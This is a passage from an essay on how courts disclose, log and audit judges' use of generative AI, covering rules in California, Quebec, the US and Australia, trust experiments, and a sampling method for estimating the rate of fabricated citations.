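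San Francisco's policy was already in force when Judge Quinn ruled on Elon Musk's motion. The Star reports that the court had not yet defined a "substantial portion". A judge who took one case from a chatbot and wrote the rest of a long ruling herself would probably not have had to disclose using it, even if the case did not exist.

The statewide rule is narrower. Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) gave every court that permits generative AI until December 15, 2025 to adopt a policy. An earlier draft had the same "substantial portion" test as San Francisco, but the final rule requires a label only if a work for the public "consists entirely" of AI output, so a clerk who rewrites one sentence of an AI-written notice no longer has to label it. A separate standard for rulings sets out only what judges "should" do, but it extends the checking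 to material that other people prepare for them.

It would be better to require disclosure whenever AI supplied a legal authority, fact or reason that is still in the final version than to base the requirement on the amount of AI text. One invented precedent can do more harm than five pages of prose that a chatbot has tidied. Requiring disclosure on this basis would have covered both federal rulings that judges withdrew in July 2025, however much of their text came from AI.

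Quebec's courts focus on which tasks a judge may give to AI. Under Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, signed on August 31, 2026, a judge may ask AI for a chronology of facts she has already identified, but should not ask it which of them matter. She may have AI correct the language of her own texts, but not of a draft judgment. She has to check every result against her notes, the recording or the original document, and she can't blame the tool for an error. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) reports that the courts had felt some urgency since March, when the newspaper La Presse found references to non-existent case law in a Quebec decision.

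In Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the chief judges declared that generative AI could not do any part of the judging. But the guidelines are only recommendations, and a party who discovered that a judge had let AI do some of the judging would still have to rely on an appeal or a disciplinary complaint.

The US federal guidance is also advisory. The Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) told the Senate that the guidance recommends extreme caution when judges use AI on novel legal questions, and encourages courts to consider defining which tasks people may use approved tools for. But the courts declined to release the text, according to Bloomberg Government, so litigants can't compare a judge's conduct with the guidance itself.

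Kyrou (2026), a judge at Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal, told Canadian colleagues that Australia has no uniform approach to AI. A national guide forbids judges to use generative AI for decision-making but doesn't define the "supportive uses" it permits. The tribunal's code for its non-judicial members is stricter. They may not use AI to produce any part of their reasons or to get feedback on reasons they have already written.

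A ban is easy to explain to the public, but a tribunal can't easily be sure that everyone is obeying it. Kyrou points out that research tools may contain AI without their users knowing, and that Microsoft's Copilot may change the substance of a text when asked to proofread it. If a tribunal announces that its members never use AI in preparing their reasons, it could be wrong without anyone having lied, and a losing party who found out would probably call it a cover-up.

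Australian courts demand more of the people who appear before them. In New South Wales, anyone who uses AI to prepare written submissions must confirm in them that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant. The Federal Court of Australia expects the person named as responsible for a document to have confirmed similar points. When that court requires disclosure, the document must state at the start where and how AI was used. Anyone who breaks these rules may have to pay the other side's costs. Judges could begin their own rulings with a similar statement about their use of AI.

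### Does disclosing AI use reduce trust?

Disclosing AI use lowers trust in most experiments. *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports a consistent drop across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that in these experiments, students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 percent less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20 percent less. The drop remained among people who often used AI themselves, and wording the disclosure more softly didn't remove it.

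Schilke and Reimann looked for the reason in a 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust*. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a coworker. Some participants learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust in him was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations. With so few people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.87 standard deviations. Participants who saw the disclosure also found his way of working less typical and thought him less committed and less authentic.

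Schilke and Reimann suggest that the penalty for disclosing AI use may shrink as AI use becomes normal. If they are right, a court should put a standard line about AI in every ruling, including those made without it, so that readers come to see the line as routine. Reporting AI use only in exceptional cases would make it stand out.

A dismissal letter from a stranger is very different from a court ruling, though. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, asking 264 people how fair legal decisions were when made by a human, an AI or both. They concluded that full automation undermines perceived fairness, but that combining the two may preserve trust. That is encouraging for a judge who uses AI but still decides the case herself, if readers believe she did.

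The amount of detail also seems to matter. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust* (2026), an experiment with 40 readers of news articles, detailed disclosures reduced trust but one-line disclosures did not. Readers checked sources more often after either kind, especially the detailed one. About two thirds preferred the detailed version, and most of those who preferred one line wanted more detail on demand. The sample is too small to settle much, but a court could easily offer that by putting one line in the ruling with a link to the rest.

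A court whose citations are sound benefits when more people check them. If disclosure leads the landlord to look up the two appeal decisions, he will find them. Disclosure is much riskier for a court that hasn't checked its citations.

This doesn't mean that silence is safer. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when someone used AI without saying so and others found out. The people in their comparison groups also had no particular reason to suspect AI. The landlord already suspects it, so the court must either explain what it did or refuse to. These experiments didn't compare those two responses after an accusation.

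A judge who used AI once for something harmless, such as correcting punctuation, could reasonably say nothing beyond the standard line. Disclosure seems clearly better for any use that could have put an invented case or fact into the ruling, because if that use were exposed later, it would be exposed along with an error. A duty to disclose also has to apply to everyone in practice, or honest judges will face a penalty that others avoid. Schilke and Reimann mention AI detectors as a way to enforce such a duty, but detectors may often flag conventional legal prose, so a court would do better to compare its disclosures with its own records.

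### Which records answer an accusation?

A record is useful if it lets somebody outside the judge's office repeat a check. For citations, the court could keep a table with one row for each authority. The row for the second appeal decision would contain the sentence in the ruling that relies on it, the paragraph of the decision that supports that sentence, and a link to the decision or a stored copy. The checker would add their name and the date. If the landlord then claimed that the decision did not exist, the clerk could send him the row.

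Ideally, someone other than the drafter should check the text, since people tend to read what they meant to write. The checker also has to open the source itself, not an AI summary of it. Bloomberg Government reports that Judge Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, requires his staff to clear new AI tools with him and to check all AI-generated content in the legal databases Westlaw or Lexis. That is a sound rule, but it will help answer a later accusation of AI error only if the staff also write down what they found.

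One named person should answer for the whole text. For a ruling this is the judge, but an audit or a safety report may have a dozen contributors who each assume that someone else has checked the sources. The named person doesn't have to do all the checking, but should be able to say who did. This also prevents an institution from simply blaming an intern or a chatbot for an error.

Keeping a log of AI use addresses a different complaint, that a machine decided the case. Quebec's guidelines come with an optional checklist for judges, which includes whether they worked out their own analysis before consulting the tool and whether they kept a record of it. If a judge wrote a dated note before opening the chatbot, finding for the tenant because of clause 14 and the photographs, that note would be good evidence that the chatbot didn't decide the case. It would be better evidence than the chat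 log alone, which couldn't show what she thought before she asked.

The log should name the tool and its version, because the same tool can behave differently a month later. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a trial in which 22 volunteer judges used nine AI assistants built for tasks such as translation and finding articles of the Civil Code. Shortly before the launch, an update to the underlying model changed the assistants' behavior so much that the team had to retest all nine, which delayed the launch by several weeks. If one version proved faulty, a court that had recorded only the name "Copilot" would not know which rulings to recheck.

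An institution can partly answer an accusation of AI use by showing when it issued the decision. Around the time of the Quebec trial of AI tools, the press reported suspicions that AI had contributed to a Superior Court judgment. The court replied that the judge had issued it before the trial began on December 8, 2025, so the trial's tools could not have been involved. That did not rule out other tools, and the court acknowledged that several of its judges had already been using consumer products such as ChatGPT on their own.

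The court should also keep every published version of a ruling available and mark any that it has replaced. Each correction should be dated and should give the old text, the new text and the judge's reason for the change. Quinn's amended order, with the wrong passage crossed out but still legible, did most of this. It would have been more convincing with a sentence about how the mistake happened.

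### How to publish an error rate for the whole process

The pilot report from the Superior Court of Québec shows why counting known mistakes isn't enough. The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations in 893 sessions, or about 1 percent at most, and called the problem "marginal and contained". But nobody had checked a random sample of the sessions, so the count includes only mistakes that somebody noticed.

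When the team deliberately tested the assistant that corrects citations, the assistant invented an author's first name in one of ten answers. That result is compatible with a true error rate from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, so it doesn't prove that the assistant was unreliable. Judges had approved of its answers in 90.9 percent of their ratings, but the court's report suggests that they may not notice rare failures, so user satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy.

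A court that wants a figure for its published decisions could draw 300 of them at random and have people look up every source. Suppose that none of the 300 contains a fabricated source. The true rate probably isn't zero, but it can't be very high either. If θ is the share of all decisions with a fabricated source, the chance of finding none in 300 is (1 − θ)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives the upper limit:

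$$(1-\theta)^{300}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1-0.05^{1/300}\approx 0.0099$$

The court can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 1 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent or more, a sample of this size would contain no errors at most about one time in twenty. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* for a sample of *n* decisions with no errors. To lower the limit to 0.1 percent, the court would need a sample of about 3,000 decisions with no errors.

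If the sample contains one faulty decision, the upper limit rises to about 1.6 percent. The court should also publish that result and identify the faulty decision. A court that publishes only samples without faulty decisions is reporting selectively, as the AI researchers did when they reported their best training runs.

The work is manageable. If each decision cites ten sources and each look-up takes three minutes, checking 300 decisions takes 150 hours, or about four weeks for one person. Someone outside the court should draw the sample and repeat at least some of the look-ups. The list they sample from has to include decisions the court later withdrew or corrected, as first issued. Otherwise a court could lower its error rate by removing faulty rulings from its website.

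The rate for AI-assisted decisions can exceed 1 percent even when the rate for all decisions is below it. If AI played a part in 30 percent of decisions, the sample contains about 90 AI-assisted ones, and the upper limit for those is 3.3 percent. A court whose critics are worried about AI should sample the assisted decisions separately, which is possible only if it has logged which decisions used AI.

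The checkers may also miss some fabricated sources. If they recognize only 80 percent of the decisions that contain one, the limit rises from 1 to about 1.2 percent. The court can measure how many they miss by mixing in some decisions with fake citations, much as Liu and colleagues planted errors in legal briefs to test AI models. It should tell the checkers beforehand that it will do this, but not which decisions are the test cases.

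The figure also covers only one kind of error. A ruling can cite real cases and misstate every one of them, or get the facts wrong, such as by describing a garage that the apartment doesn't have. Checking whether each source supports the sentence that cites it would take longer, and reviewers would sometimes disagree, so the court should report the rate of those errors separately. The figure describes past decisions, so it won't apply to next year's if the court changes its AI tool or stops checking citations.

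Even a very low figure wouldn't excuse the court from answering the landlord if he names a citation.

### A proportionate reply

The size of the reply should depend on how specific the accusation is. If the landlord writes only that AI makes things up, a full investigation would waste time and encourage other losing parties to try the same thing. A short reply is enough:

> The court issued this ruling on March 3. The judge named on page 1 decided the case. You can read both appeal decisions at the links below. If you think a particular passage is wrong, please tell the clerk which one.

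This invites him to turn a vague complaint into one that somebody can check. The court should still count the vague complaints, because the Horizon scandal showed what can happen when an institution dismisses each one separately. A sudden increase would be a good reason to draw a new sample early.

If someone writes that the second decision cited on page 4 of a ruling does not exist, the court clerk should look it up that day. If it exists, the clerk can reply with just a link and the relevant paragraph. The court doesn't have to add that judges work hard or that its AI policy is strict, because neither bears on whether the decision exists.

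If the cited decision does not exist, the court should say so in a dated notice added to the ruling. The parties will care most about whether the landlord still owes the $3,400, which a press officer can't decide. The judge should hear from both sides and explain whether clause 14, the photographs and the other appeal decision are enough without the invented one. If she no longer has the power to reopen the case, the notice should tell the parties how to appeal. If the court says that "the error does not affect the result", it should give reasons, which some consultants have failed to do with their reports.

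When the landlord complains about the garage on page 5, the judge should correct the page if the apartment has no garage, and should also say whether AI drafted it, because the landlord has found a real mistake and only the court knows what caused it.

Sometimes a court can't discuss a case because an appeal is pending. The Superior Court of Québec, citing its duty of reserve, refused to comment on the judgment the press had questioned, but still gave the relevant dates. Other courts could also state when a ruling came out and which tools the court provided, without giving an opinion on who should win.

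An audit office or a safety evaluator can reply in the same way, using invoices or transcripts instead of appeal decisions. Both usually have more freedom than a judge to recalculate a result and publish the new figure immediately.

### Would logs expose a judge's private deliberations?

A judge may try out an argument in a chatbot and later reject it. If her prompts became public, a losing party would want to quote that argument. The limits on questioning judges exist partly to prevent this. Judges who expect their prompts to become public may also stop using the official tool and use a private one that leaves the court no record.

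The public part of a court's log of its AI use doesn't need to contain prompts or drafts. An entry such as "Translation of two letters from French, checked by the clerk on March 1" is enough to answer most questions. The court can seal the prompts and drafts, and let another judge inspect them only if a party finds an error that anyone can confirm.

Quebec's guidelines reduce the problem further by advising judges not to give AI tools any draft judgments or notes on a pending case. If judges follow this advice, their logs should contain little deliberation. If a log contains a lot, the judge has ignored the advice, and an inspection would be more justified. This argument is weaker for a court with its own secure system, where judges might properly work on drafts. In the Quebec trial, only the individual judge could see the history of each session, which protects deliberation well but prevents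 anyone else from using the history to confirm the judge's account.

### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Sometimes it does, as the Quebec guidelines warn. In the trial's final survey, 16 of 19 judges agreed that the assistants had helped them do certain tasks more efficiently, while 9 said the assistants' answers needed significant checking. The judges had volunteered for the trial, and it had no control group, so we can't tell from the survey how many hours the assistants saved.

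Rodriguez offers a much larger estimate. He had written a 130-page ruling in the ordinary way, then asked an AI tool to draft the findings of fact from public documents in the case. He told Bloomberg Government that with AI the parties could have had an answer in two months instead of ten, including the time to check it. That may be too optimistic, because he already knew the evidence and could spot a wrong finding much faster than a judge reading the file for the first time.

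The comparison should count only the checking that AI adds, not checks a careful court would make anyway, such as looking up the citations in a draft. For a reworded paragraph, the added check may take a minute's comparison with the judge's original. For a summary of 3,000 pages of testimony, it could mean reading all 3,000 pages, and then the judge may as well write the summary herself. If a task takes longer to check than to do, the court shouldn't give it to AI. Skipping the check would save time only until the court had to deal with an error, such as an invented witness.

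### What if hostile readers still don't believe it?

A politician's loyal supporters may keep saying that a machine wrote a ruling long after the court has published its records, but the records are still useful to people who have to act on the decision. If a tenant wins an order against a landlord, an appeal judge needs to know whether the citation in it exists, and so does a judge in another county whom the tenant asks to enforce it. Neither has much reason to care what the landlord's supporters think. A journalist who can follow a link to the appeal decision is also less likely to report the accusation as one side's word against the other's.

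A hostile city council or company can often ignore an audit or safety report, so it may help to agree on the method before anyone knows the result. An evaluator could show a company the grading rules, the planned human checks and the procedure for disputing a transcript, and ask for written objections. If the company accepts all of that in March and announces in June that AI graders can't be trusted, its customers will at least know that it raised no such objection before it saw the score.
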